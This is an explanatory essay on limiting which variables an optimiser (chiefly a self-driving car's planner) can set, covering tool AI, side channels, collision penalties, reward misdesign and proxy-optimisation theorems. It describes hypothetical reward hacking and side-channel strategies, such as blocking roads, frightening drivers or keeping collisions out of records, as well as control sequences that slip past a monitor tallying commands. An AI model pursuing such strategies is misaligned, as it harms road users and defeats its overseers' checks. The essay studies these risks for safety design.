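# Restricting the variables an AI system can set as a safety measure, and the side-channel strategies that remain

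## What it means to let an optimiser set only certain variables

An optimiser is a program that searches for the choice that scores best on some measure. One proposal for keeping AI systems safe is to let such a program set only a few quantities. Suppose a self-driving car's software can set only the steering angle and the brake force. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, predicts the results of different sequences of steering and braking, and begins to carry out the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty. The penalty is large for collisions and small for lateness or jolting. Each new calculation starts from wherever the car is by then.

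Control engineers commonly describe driving this way. Gerdes and Thornton, writing on automated vehicles, define the task as choosing control inputs (for a car, the brake, throttle, steering and gear position) to achieve a set of goals. Two inputs are enough to show the idea.

An *action variable* is a quantity the system itself sets, such as a self-driving car's steering angle or brake force. The *state* is the facts about the world that the actions can change, including the car's position and speed, where the other vehicles are, and what their drivers do next. A *world model* is whatever the system uses to predict the results of its actions. The *objective* is the function of outcomes that the system is built or trained to optimise, and the *horizon* is how far ahead outcomes count towards it. With a horizon of five seconds, a traffic jam that forms ten minutes later does not count towards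 the car's objective.

The software starts from a state s₀ and considers sequences of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The world model f gives s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), up to the horizon, and the software picks the sequence whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. The *restriction* is the design choice to let the system set only a short, fixed list of action variables. It limits what a may contain but doesn't change s, f or the cost.

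A planner searches with a model each time it acts. A learner acquires its behaviour beforehand, through reinforcement learning. It drives in a simulator or on real roads, and a training algorithm scores the trials and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps a situation to an action) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The *evaluation signal* is the measurement used for scoring. For the planner it is the predicted cost, so an effect missing from the model cannot influence the choice. But a learner trained on real roads can pick up a habit that works through an effect no model represents, because training depends only on the score.

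### The proposal at its strongest

If a car's software can set only the steering and brakes, every option it searches is a list of steering angles and brake forces. Even if disabling every other car on the road were the surest way to avoid collisions, the software could not select that action, because it has no variable for it. A longer or cleverer search, or a faster computer, would not add one. Engineers can check this restriction without understanding the software, by looking at what it is wired to.

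Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) gives this argument some support. It distinguishes programs that solve a formal problem, as a linear program solver does, from those that systematically push their surroundings in some direction, as a person does. A program does not become the second kind of optimiser by being very good at solving formal problems. Skalse compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver. On this view, a powerful driving optimiser is a powerful solver of a steering and braking problem, and there is no reason to expect it to become the second kind of optimiser.

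I think the argument is sound for the solver on its own but weaker for the car. A commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that if someone encoded the world's dynamics as a logic formula and used a very strong solver to find actions that achieve some goal, the result would look like the kind of optimiser that steers its environment. A driving planner works this way, because its formal problem contains a model of the road and the car executes the answer.

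### Three things "restricted" may mean

People may call a system restricted because it has a short list of outputs, because its world model contains few states, or because its effects on the world stay within some bound. Letting an optimiser set only certain variables restricts it in the first sense, which does not imply either of the others.

The number of outputs a system has does not show how much its world model covers. A chess program outputs one move at a time, and its model holds sixty-four squares and the rules of the game. A self-driving car's software outputs two numbers at a time, but the network that computes them may have learnt from years of video how pedestrians hesitate and how other drivers respond to a car that edges forward.

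A list of the variables a system can set doesn't capture all the effects of setting them. The blog Educated Guesswork discusses a resident whose driveway Waymo's driverless cars kept using to turn round. Waymo replied that its vehicles had followed the same road rules as any other car. The blog agrees, and adds that one driver turning there is no trouble, but a whole fleet doing so is a disaster for the resident, even though each car used only its ordinary controls. It describes misaligned incentives as the obvious explanation, but exactly what went wrong as harder to identify.

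Listing a system's action variables also implies that it affects the world only through them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, contrasts agents that stand apart from their environment with agents that are physically part of it. A car is physically part of its environment because it takes up space on the road, and other drivers see it and react, whatever its designers listed as its outputs.

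Some proposals aim at effects directly. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz wants large effects confined to a chosen domain. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* describes systems that optimise only some dimensions of the state space. Both limit states rather than the variables the AI can set.

### Tool AI, an early relative

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed limiting an AI system to one output, a result shown to a person. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the driver take it or ask for another.

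Karnofsky described two kinds of program that both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. An "agent" then executes A. A "tool" summarises the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably bring about along the way, and which other actions score well. Programmers can replace the execution with a display wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. Neither calculating nor displaying is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, though it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He thought that people should by default picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a tool.

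He answered three common objections. The first was that a tool must act to gather data. He said that a tool takes its data set as fixed and can print a suggestion for collecting more. He also said that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Finally, he doubted that programmers who built agents anyway, in a hurry to outrun their rivals, would use anyone's safety theory.

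*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (Ben West, 2023) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply for the Singularity Institute as saying that tool AI is nontrivial and not obviously how AGI should or will be developed. Much of the difficulty lies in how the tool presents its results. Somebody has to specify what makes a summary good, and if the program selects summaries by their effect on the reader, the reader's beliefs become part of what it optimises. Even if it doesn't, a summary may omit the drawback that people would care about most, as Stuart Armstrong noted, according to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, offers two plans, which are to kill all humans or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. This arrangement relies on the person reading the list to reject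 dangerous plans, which works for those two but much less well for plans that nobody can evaluate.

Gwern adds that people ask for directions in order to follow them. When many drivers follow directions from Google Maps, the advice changes the traffic, even though Google Maps has no action variable for traffic. Routes that are best for each driver separately can slow traffic across the whole area.

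Another objection concerns the search itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Skalse quotes, suggested that software planning its own search might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse thinks Bostrom doesn't explain how the software would go from solving a problem to steering the world. Commenters tried to explain this step. One imagined an optimiser that searches through possible programs, predicts which one will answer a question fastest, and runs it. The chosen program might make the computer emit radio signals, get onto the internet and buy better hardware. The same commenter noted that scoring each program on a speed estimate from a fixed formula would prevent this particular strategy, because real-world speed would no longer affect the score.

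Gwern also expects agents to outcompete tools economically. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no software improvement can make the system more than twice as fast, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the human. Gwern puts even more weight on intelligence. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from and how much computation to use on a question, so agents should become better than tools at inference and learning. Karnofsky moved partly towards this view, as he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). The fuller account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning makes the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get. He still saw some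 potential in tools, but they have not become the default, since the leading language models now work as agents.

The economic objection is weak against the restricted car, because the car already executes its own decisions. A tool can recommend any action a human could perform but cannot carry it out, whereas the car acts without asking but controls only its steering and brakes. The traffic example from the tool debate does carry over to the car, since it shows a permitted output having large effects through a route that is not on the list.

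### Side channels, and when a system will use one

A *side channel* is a causal route that the designers did not intend or model, leading from a permitted action to the objective. A *side-channel strategy* is a course of action that scores well by using one. The idea comes from computer security. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave the name "covert channels" to routes "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the load of the computer it shares with others. The term "side channel" came later, in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, which introduced attacks on ciphers that use data from the implementation, such as how long an encryption takes.

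In those cases information leaks out, while in the car's case the route carries influence over outcomes, but Lampson's view of the defender's job still applies. He thought the number of channels in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that a defender must list them all and block each one. He also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Listing the channels is presumably harder for traffic, because nobody designed its behaviour the way people design an operating system.

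*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes a thought experiment similar to the car example. A company deploys millions of self-driving cars that keep learning on real roads, with a reward for safety, usefulness and comfort. One day all the cars stop. When the puzzled passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway, smoothly and at exactly the legal speed. There are no accidents, and the reward is at its maximum because the designers forgot to reward carrying people. Locking the doors requires an extra action variable, but the cars get the passengers out just by stopping.

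A system can use a side-channel strategy only if four conditions hold. The list is a way to organise the question, not an established result.

1. Permitted actions can produce the effect.
2. The effect appears in the world model or in the evaluation signal.
3. The effect improves the score.
4. The search finds the strategy.

A car can still "disable the other cars" using only the permitted actions of steering and braking. On a narrow road, it can slow down gently, turn across both lanes and stop, which immobilises everything behind it.

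Whether the effect appears in the world model depends on how the model treats other drivers. If it holds their paths fixed whatever the car does, it predicts that they will drive straight into the obstacle, and the planner rejects the manoeuvre. A better model, in which drivers brake for obstacles, predicts a road full of stationary cars. For a system that learns by trial and error, where the trials take place matters more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend a simulator, where the score can reflect only what the simulator contains, and they regard reinforcement learning in the real world as categorically unsafe. They also prove that a person can check the result by watching a random sample of simulated drives. If about 300 drives are all acceptable, the person can be 95% confident that at most one drive in a hundred is bad. The proof assumes that the person recognises a bad drive when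 they see one, and it covers only the simulated world.

The manoeuvre must also improve the score. Blocking the road makes the car late, so the result depends on the weight on lateness, the size of the collision penalty and the planning horizon. Finally, the search has to find the manoeuvre. A planner that tries only small variations on keeping to its lane will never evaluate parking across the road, however well that would score.

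The Waymo driveway shows why the score matters to the definition. Nothing in the published account suggests that annoying the neighbours helped the cars' score; the annoyance was a by-product of using a convenient place to turn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish "strategic" failures, in which the learner changes the world while optimising its reward, from "agnostic" ones, in which harm follows later from a system that was not optimising for it, as when professional drivers lose their jobs. They set agnostic failures aside as a problem of technology in general, which seems too quick, since the neighbours are disturbed either way. The distinction is still useful because changing the score can remove the motive for a side-channel strategy but does nothing about a by-product that was never in the score.

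Of the four conditions, the restriction directly affects only what permitted actions can produce. It does rule out some outcomes, since no pattern of steering and braking will cut another car's fuel line from fifty metres away. A more capable system with the same two controls has no new physical powers when it acts, but it may model how other drivers react and search manoeuvres its predecessor never tried.

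## How a driving objective is written and what a collision penalty does

The restriction fixes which sequences of steering and braking a car's software may choose from, and the cost function determines which one it picks. A typical cost function adds up penalties for slow progress, discomfort, broken rules and collisions, each multiplied by a weight. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, describe a planner of this kind and tested it on a real car. It has two action variables, the steering angle δ and the acceleration a, where negative acceleration means braking. In simplified form, it chooses

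(δ₀, a₀), (δ₁, a₁), (δ₂, a₂), … up to the horizon

to minimise

J = Σ (progress cost + comfort cost + collision cost),

where the sum runs over all the time steps. The horizon is six seconds and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a plan is about 120 numbers.

The progress cost depends on how far the car's speed is from a target of 90% of the speed limit. It equals the square of the excess when the car is above the target and rises much more gently when the car is below it, because dense traffic often forces cars to go slowly. This term therefore covers both progress and obeying the speed limit. The comfort cost grows with forward or sideways acceleration and with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The collision cost, or *collision penalty*, grows with the estimated chance that the car will overlap with another road user, given the uncertainty about that road user's position.

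To predict its own movement, the planner needs a model of the car. *Comfort by Construction* describes the kinematic bicycle model as the standard choice for planners and driving simulators. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) explains that the model merges the two wheels of each axle into one and ignores tyre slip, yet follows real cars closely in everyday driving. One step of length Δt looks like this:

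- x′ = x + v cos ψ Δt
- y′ = y + v sin ψ Δt
- ψ′ = ψ + (v/ℓ) tan δ Δt
- v′ = v + a Δt

Here x and y give the position of the rear axle, ψ is the car's heading, v its speed and ℓ the distance between the axles. A prime marks the value one step later. The details vary between planners. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), for example, uses acceleration and the rate at which the steering angle changes as its action variables, and limits the steering angle to 0.667 radians (about 38 degrees) in either direction.

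None of these equations includes other road users. A separate part of the world model predicts what they will do, and the collision penalty depends on those predictions.

### The weights of one published planner

Typaldos, Papageorgiou and Papamichail (2021), in *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles*, give a full set of weights for a motorway planner. Its two action variables are forward jerk and sideways acceleration, and the car then follows the planned path by steering, accelerating and braking. The horizon is eight seconds, in 32 steps of a quarter of a second. At each step the planner adds up eight terms:

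| Term | Weight | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jerk | 1.5 | Square of the forward jerk |
| Forward acceleration | 1.0 | Its square, which also approximates fuel use |
| Sideways acceleration | 1.5 | Its square |
| Speed error | 0.05 | Square of the gap between actual and desired speed |
| Sideways speed | 1.0 | Its square, to discourage needless lane changes |
| Leaving the road | 15 | Square of the distance past a line 1.4 m inside the road's edge |
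| Collision | 15 | Close to 1 inside a zone around each other vehicle, close to 0 outside |
| Reversing | 1.0 | A smooth penalty on negative speed |

The collision weight is 15 and the speed weight is 0.05, a ratio of 300. Because the speed error is squared and the collision term never exceeds 1 per vehicle, a speed error of more than about 17 m/s is still penalized more per step than being in another vehicle's zone.

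Suppose a car with a desired speed of 30 m/s comes up behind one doing 15 m/s, and the other lanes are full. Following it adds 0.05 × 15² = 11.25 per step to the objective being minimised, or 360 over the whole horizon. The zone around the slower car is nearly 60 metres long at these speeds, because it includes a safe following distance. A car that stayed at 30 m/s would cross the zone in about four seconds, adding roughly 235, and would add nothing after that while it travelled at its desired speed. By this rough calculation, which leaves out the braking term, driving through the other car gives a lower total than following it, because the model doesn't include what an impact does to a car.

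Typaldos and colleagues write that, in rare cases, "it may appear less costly to crash with the leading vehicle" for a few steps and then meet every goal for the rest of the horizon. They added an override outside the cost function. If a plan contains a crash, the software discards it, lowers the desired speed (for example, to 95% of the leading vehicle's speed), halves the horizon and plans again.

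They chose the weights by trial and error in many simulated driving situations. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Planning by Simulation*, give collisions a weight of 14 against 1 for speed, and say only that they set the weights by convention. *Switching Sampling Space of Model Predictive Path-Integral Controller* (2024) sets a penalty of 50 for each step spent in collision and 40 times the squared distance from the planned path. If that distance is in metres, being 1.2 metres off the path adds a larger penalty than a step in collision. None of these numbers came from an estimate of how bad a crash is.

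### Predict, optimise, execute, repeat

*Model predictive control*, the "MPC" in the title of Taş and colleagues' paper, is a cycle of planning, carrying out the first part of the plan and planning again.

Typaldos and colleagues' planner took about 27 to 57 milliseconds on average to solve the problem with the bicycle model, depending on the scenario. Because the car keeps moving during the calculation, the planner holds the first few actions fixed. The car can follow a plan for up to four seconds, but the planner makes a new one sooner if, say, another vehicle leaves its predicted path or a new vehicle appears.

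Repeating the calculation corrects many prediction errors because each round starts from fresh measurements, but it does not correct errors in the cost function, which is the same in every round.

The car's behavior also depends on how the algorithm searches for a plan. Typaldos and colleagues' main algorithm gradually improves a first guess. If that guess contains no lane change, the result usually stays in lane, even where changing lanes would score better on the objective. They therefore run a cruder search first and use its result as the first guess. This search considers only three accelerations and three lane choices at each step, but it covers all their combinations with at most one lane change per plan. The car then changes lanes where it previously wouldn't have, although its action variables and weights are the same.

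### What a larger penalty buys

A planner usually can't be certain whether an action will lead to a collision, so many planners multiply the collision penalty by the probability of a collision. *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach, minimising the expected cost over the predicted futures, as the usual one when predictions are probabilistic.

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry. Overtaking would reduce the time cost by 5 units but add a collision risk of 3 in 10,000. With a collision penalty of 10,000, the added risk has an expected cost of 0.0003 × 10,000 = 3, which is less than 5, so the car overtakes. With a penalty of 100,000, the expected cost is 30, so the car waits.

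In general, if overtaking saves S and adds a risk p, and the penalty is P, the car overtakes when pP < S. The break-even risk is therefore

p* = S / P.

The highest predicted collision risk at which the car will overtake is 1 in 2,000 with the smaller penalty and 1 in 20,000 with the larger one. The choice of penalty therefore determines how much risk the car will accept for a given saving. Because this risk is the car's own prediction, a car that underestimates the danger will overtake too often whatever the penalty.

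The same arithmetic applies to anything that makes a collision less likely. If a manoeuvre adds a penalty of c and lowers the predicted risk by Δp, it is worth doing when Δp × P > c, where P is the collision penalty. Suppose the car can straddle two lanes so that nobody can pass it, which adds a penalty of 20 units for lost time and lowers the predicted risk by 4 in 10,000. With a collision penalty of 10,000, the reduction is worth 4 units and the car stays in its lane. Raising the collision penalty to 100,000, the increase that stopped the risky overtaking, makes the reduction worth 40 units, so the car blocks the traffic behind it.

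The designers wanted more careful driving, but the formula rewards any fall in the predicted risk. The car can lower that risk by leaving a longer gap, but also by driving in a way that frightens other people into keeping back. It might also lower the predicted risk by moving to where its sensors can't see a cyclist, if the world model leaves out cyclists the sensors can't see. A system that learns from recorded collisions can score as well by keeping a collision out of the records as by preventing it.

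Cui and colleagues ran into a related problem while training the part of their system that predicts traffic. They rewarded it for predicting varied futures that would require different reactions from the car. They note that this reward could be "cheated" by making other road users appear right in front of the car, so they froze the component that turns the trained part's output into predicted paths. That way, training could not make the paths unrealistic.

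Raising the penalty further doesn't solve this, because there is nearly always some risk left to reduce. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, maximising the expected score means using any spare resources to make it slightly surer. A very large collision penalty similarly gives a car reason to give up other parts of its score for tiny reductions in risk, by whatever permitted means it can find.

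### Penalties and hard constraints

A designer can forbid risky plans instead of penalizing them. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet, such as a collision risk below 1 in 10,000. This constraint would rule out the overtaking manoeuvre, which has a risk of 3 in 10,000, whether it saved 5 units or 5,000.

Constraints also change the incentive to use side channels. Once a plan meets the limit, lowering the risk further doesn't improve its score, so a car already within the limit has no reason to block the road for safety. The incentive returns when the limit rules out a valuable plan. If the car could bring the risk of overtaking below 1 in 10,000 by pressuring an oncoming driver to slow down, it would then be allowed to overtake and would gain the full saving of 5 units. Like a penalty, a constraint on predicted risk also depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

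In practice, sometimes no plan meets the constraint. If another car swerves in front, every available action may carry a risk above the limit, and the solver then has no plan to return. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) handles this by adding *slack variables* to its collision constraints, which let a plan break a constraint by some amount. Designers normally add a term to the cost function that grows with that amount, so the constraint becomes a penalty again.

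Taş and colleagues use both methods. Their collision penalty covers the whole six-second plan, while the hard constraints apply only to roughly its first 0.4 seconds in most of their tests. The constraints still offer some protection beyond that point, because some of them require that the car could still brake safely to a stop afterwards. These are *chance constraints*, which must hold with at least a set probability. Taş and colleagues point out that such constraints limit the probability of a bad outcome but don't rule it out. Other designers constrain the car with formal rules about safe distances.

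### How much crashing published objectives accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much risk researchers' objectives implied. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.

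The simplest test in "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. People would prefer the second, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score.

A second test asks how often a car could crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. If r is the chance of a crash, the break-even point is where

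score(parked) = (1 − r) × score(success) + r × score(crash).

If staying parked scores 0, a successful trip S and a crash −P, this gives r = S/(S + P). When P is much larger than S, r is almost exactly the break-even risk from the overtaking example. Knox and colleagues converted the results into kilometres per collision and compared them with figures for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated those drivers do would still score no worse than one that stayed parked.

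The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The reward functions also came from research projects, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies put on the road.

If a learner that drives badly is penalized heavily for every crash during training, it may learn that the best policy is to stay parked, and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies keeping the penalty low permanently. Designers could choose the right penalty first, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the full value as the driving improves.

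At least 13 of the 19 reward functions also had the fault of rewarding ways of driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes, rather than results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The researchers who used the racing game reported that their cars took worse lines through the course partly because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

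All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward functions used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no spectacular loopholes in the driving literature, since the designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. But this tuning fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of tests and one length of training. A stronger algorithm or a longer run might still find strategies that never came up during tuning.

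Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for designers, including these comparisons. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions. It also noted that one of the eight, checking whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, is impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving.

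### Few action variables, or few quantities in the objective

A car can look like a narrow system because it has few action variables or because its objective counts few things, but these two limits have very different effects on safety. Niu and colleagues' planner searches over only the target speed and scores the results on progress, smoothness, hard braking and collisions. A designer could add fifty more terms to the objective without adding an action variable, or keep the objective and let the software also control the steering, horn and headlights.

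A short list of action variables limits what the car can do, but if the objective also covers only a few quantities, the car can sacrifice everything else without lowering its score. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that counts progress but not the passengers' experience. The resulting car may accelerate and brake violently, because its score doesn't penalize this. They list eight kinds of outcome that a driving objective should cover, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car. The distance driven per collision, a common measure of safety, covers only two of them.

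Russell (2014) described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

The word "often" matters because a variable outside the objective moves to an extreme only if moving it improves something the objective counts. The colour of the car's seats and the comfort of its passengers are both outside the objective. Optimisation won't change the colour, which has no effect on journey time, but it can reduce comfort, because braking harder lets the car brake later and shorten the trip. For the restricted car, the n variables include everything its steering and braking can affect, and the vulnerable ones are those it can sacrifice to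 save time or lower the predicted risk.

### When optimising a proxy does harm

A *proxy* is a simplified measure that stands in for what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the worry about incomplete proxies as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off whenever any of them rises. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

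The first result is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so the process would not yet have converged.

This alone does not make the person worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives a condition under which they eventually won't. For any level of wellbeing u, the set of states that resources allow and that are at least as good as u must be *compact*. Here that means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads either to a state that resources don't allow or to one worse than u. If this condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every level u, however low, the robot eventually drives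 the person's wellbeing down to u or below, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the proxy contains only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens if the proxy contains any other pair of these attributes.

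Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem's condition doesn't capture when proxies fail. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a total value of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, but the floor of zero on beauty limits the damage.

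In another way, Neth thinks the condition is too strong. It rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy for long enough always leaves people worse off than at the start.

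Actual Balance seems plausible for driving. Suppose a car's objective counts journey time and collisions but not whether people feel able to cross the street, as they mostly do now. A city where nobody dared to cross would be worse than today's, however fast and collision-free the journeys were.

But these results concern a system that can keep improving its proxy until no further gain is possible, and a planner with an eight-second horizon and two action variables is far more limited. In the model, restricting the action variables can help by keeping the floors high. If no pattern of steering and braking can push an attribute below a certain level, the loss in that attribute stops there. Whether the floors are high enough depends on what steering and braking can bring about. The theorem doesn't cover that, or how quickly harm would occur.

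Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two more hopeful results. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, any gain in a properly built proxy is a real gain. And if a person regularly replaces the proxy with one that counts the attributes that matter most at that moment, a robot that wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast will make things better, at least until the attributes matter about equally. Neth objects that both remedies are demanding. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, so they can hardly check that the unmeasured things are staying constant. He makes the more modest suggestion of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse, which requires people to notice in time and the system to let itself be stopped.

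Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can know in advance when to stop optimising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a trained system always departs somewhat from its designers' intentions, because nobody can write those intentions down perfectly and training on limited data never satisfies even the written objective exactly. Without a mathematical description of that gap, they say, nobody can calculate how much optimisation will turn it into serious harm, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument is weaker for a driving planner with two action variables and a short horizon, because not knowing where optimisation becomes dangerous doesn't show that such a planner is near that point.

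*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimisation power as a way to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. Restricting the action variables is a different measure, because the software can still search all the permitted sequences of steering and braking as thoroughly as its computer allows.

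## Why a few controls can still have many effects

How much harm a restricted system can do depends on its *reachable set*, the states that some sequence of permitted actions can bring about. This set can be large even with only two action variables, because a sequence of actions can achieve things that no single action can, and every action is also a physical event with effects besides the one its designers intended.

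### Moving sideways without a sideways control

Imagine a small robot with two wheels on one axle. It has two action variables: how far it rolls, forwards or backwards, and how far it turns on the spot. Its state has three parts, the coordinates x and y and the heading. Neither control points sideways, but LaValle (2020), in *Lie brackets*, shows that the robot can move sideways by rolling forwards, turning, rolling back and turning back. If each roll is 0.3 metres and each turn is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the moves work out like this:

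| Move | x (m) | y (m) | Heading (rad) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards 0.3 m | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Left 0.3 rad | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Back 0.3 m | 0.013 | −0.089 | 0.3 |
| Right 0.3 rad | 0.013 | −0.089 | 0 |

The robot rolls back along a slightly different line from the one it took forwards, so it ends at x = 0.3 − 0.3 cos 0.3 and y = −0.3 sin 0.3. This is about 9 centimetres to the right of its starting point, and it faces the same way as before. Its commands cancel exactly, because it rolled as far back as forwards and turned as far right as left. A monitor that kept a running total for each control would end at zero on both.

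LaValle derives a general formula. Suppose the state s changes at the rate f(s)u₁ + g(s)u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two controls and f and g are the directions in which they push the state. If each of the four moves lasts a short time Δt, the total displacement is approximately

(Δt)² [f, g], where [f, g] = (∂g/∂s) f − (∂f/∂s) g.

This quantity, the *Lie bracket*, measures how much the order of the moves matters. For the robot, it points straight to the right, and with moves of 0.3 the formula gives 0.09 metres, close to the exact 0.089.

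The sideways shift per round is proportional to the square of the step size, so small moves are inefficient. Eleven rounds of the 0.3 moves shift the robot nearly a metre sideways and 15 centimetres forwards, with 6.6 metres of rolling. With moves a tenth as large, the forward drift falls to 1.5 centimetres, but shifting the robot a metre sideways takes about 1,100 rounds and 67 metres of rolling. An objective that penalises lost time would therefore discourage this strategy but not prevent it.

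The Chow–Rashevskii theorem gives conditions under which such shuffling opens up every direction. LaValle (2020), in *Controllability of driftless systems*, states it for systems that meet the first two conditions below, where the third then decides the matter:

1. The system has no drift, so it stays still when every control is at zero.
2. Each control can take small values in both directions.
3. The directions of the controls, together with their Lie brackets, the brackets of those brackets and so on, span all n dimensions of the state.

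The system can then move in any direction from its current state and follow any smooth path as closely as desired. If the bracket condition holds at every state, a permitted path joins any two states in a connected space. *The Poincare Lemma in subriemannian geometry* (Harms, 2008) also covers this result. Since n can be much larger than the number of controls, the number of controls doesn't limit how many dimensions they can reach.

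The same mathematics can also show that a restriction holds. For example, a pen plotter might have one motor that moves the pen left and right and another that moves it up and down the page. The order of those moves doesn't matter, so their Lie bracket is zero, and no sequence of commands will lift the pen off the paper. An engineer can verify this with a short calculation.

A car is more like the robot than the plotter. It turns only while it rolls, so it has to manoeuvre in arcs, as in parallel parking. According to Modern Robotics' *Controllability of Wheeled Mobile Robots*, a reverse gear is enough to make a car locally controllable from every position and heading. Reeds and Shepp found that the shortest path for a simple model of such a car needs at most five pieces, each a straight line or an arc. Sussmann and Tang rederived this result with general optimal control methods. Jaulin's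 *Controlling independently the heading and the position of a Dubins car* (2024) uses Lie brackets to make a car follow a path while pointing in another direction, "at least from a theoretical point of view".

The condition about drift is a bigger obstacle. Chow's theorem covers systems that can retrace every path backwards, a property that Sussmann calls "somewhat unnatural". A car at 30 m/s keeps moving when nobody touches the controls, and with braking of 8 m/s² it needs about 56 metres to stop. At motorway speed, the car can therefore reach far fewer states by steering and braking in the next few seconds than it can in a car park. It can always slow to a crawl first, but any benefit may fall outside a planner's six-second horizon.

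### How many choices two controls allow

If software sets two controls ten times a second, and each control has 256 possible settings (8 bits), it sends 2 × 8 × 10 = 160 bits per second. That is 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes, an hour, about as much as 12,000 words of plain text. A six-second plan takes 960 bits, so there are roughly 10²⁸⁹ possible plans.

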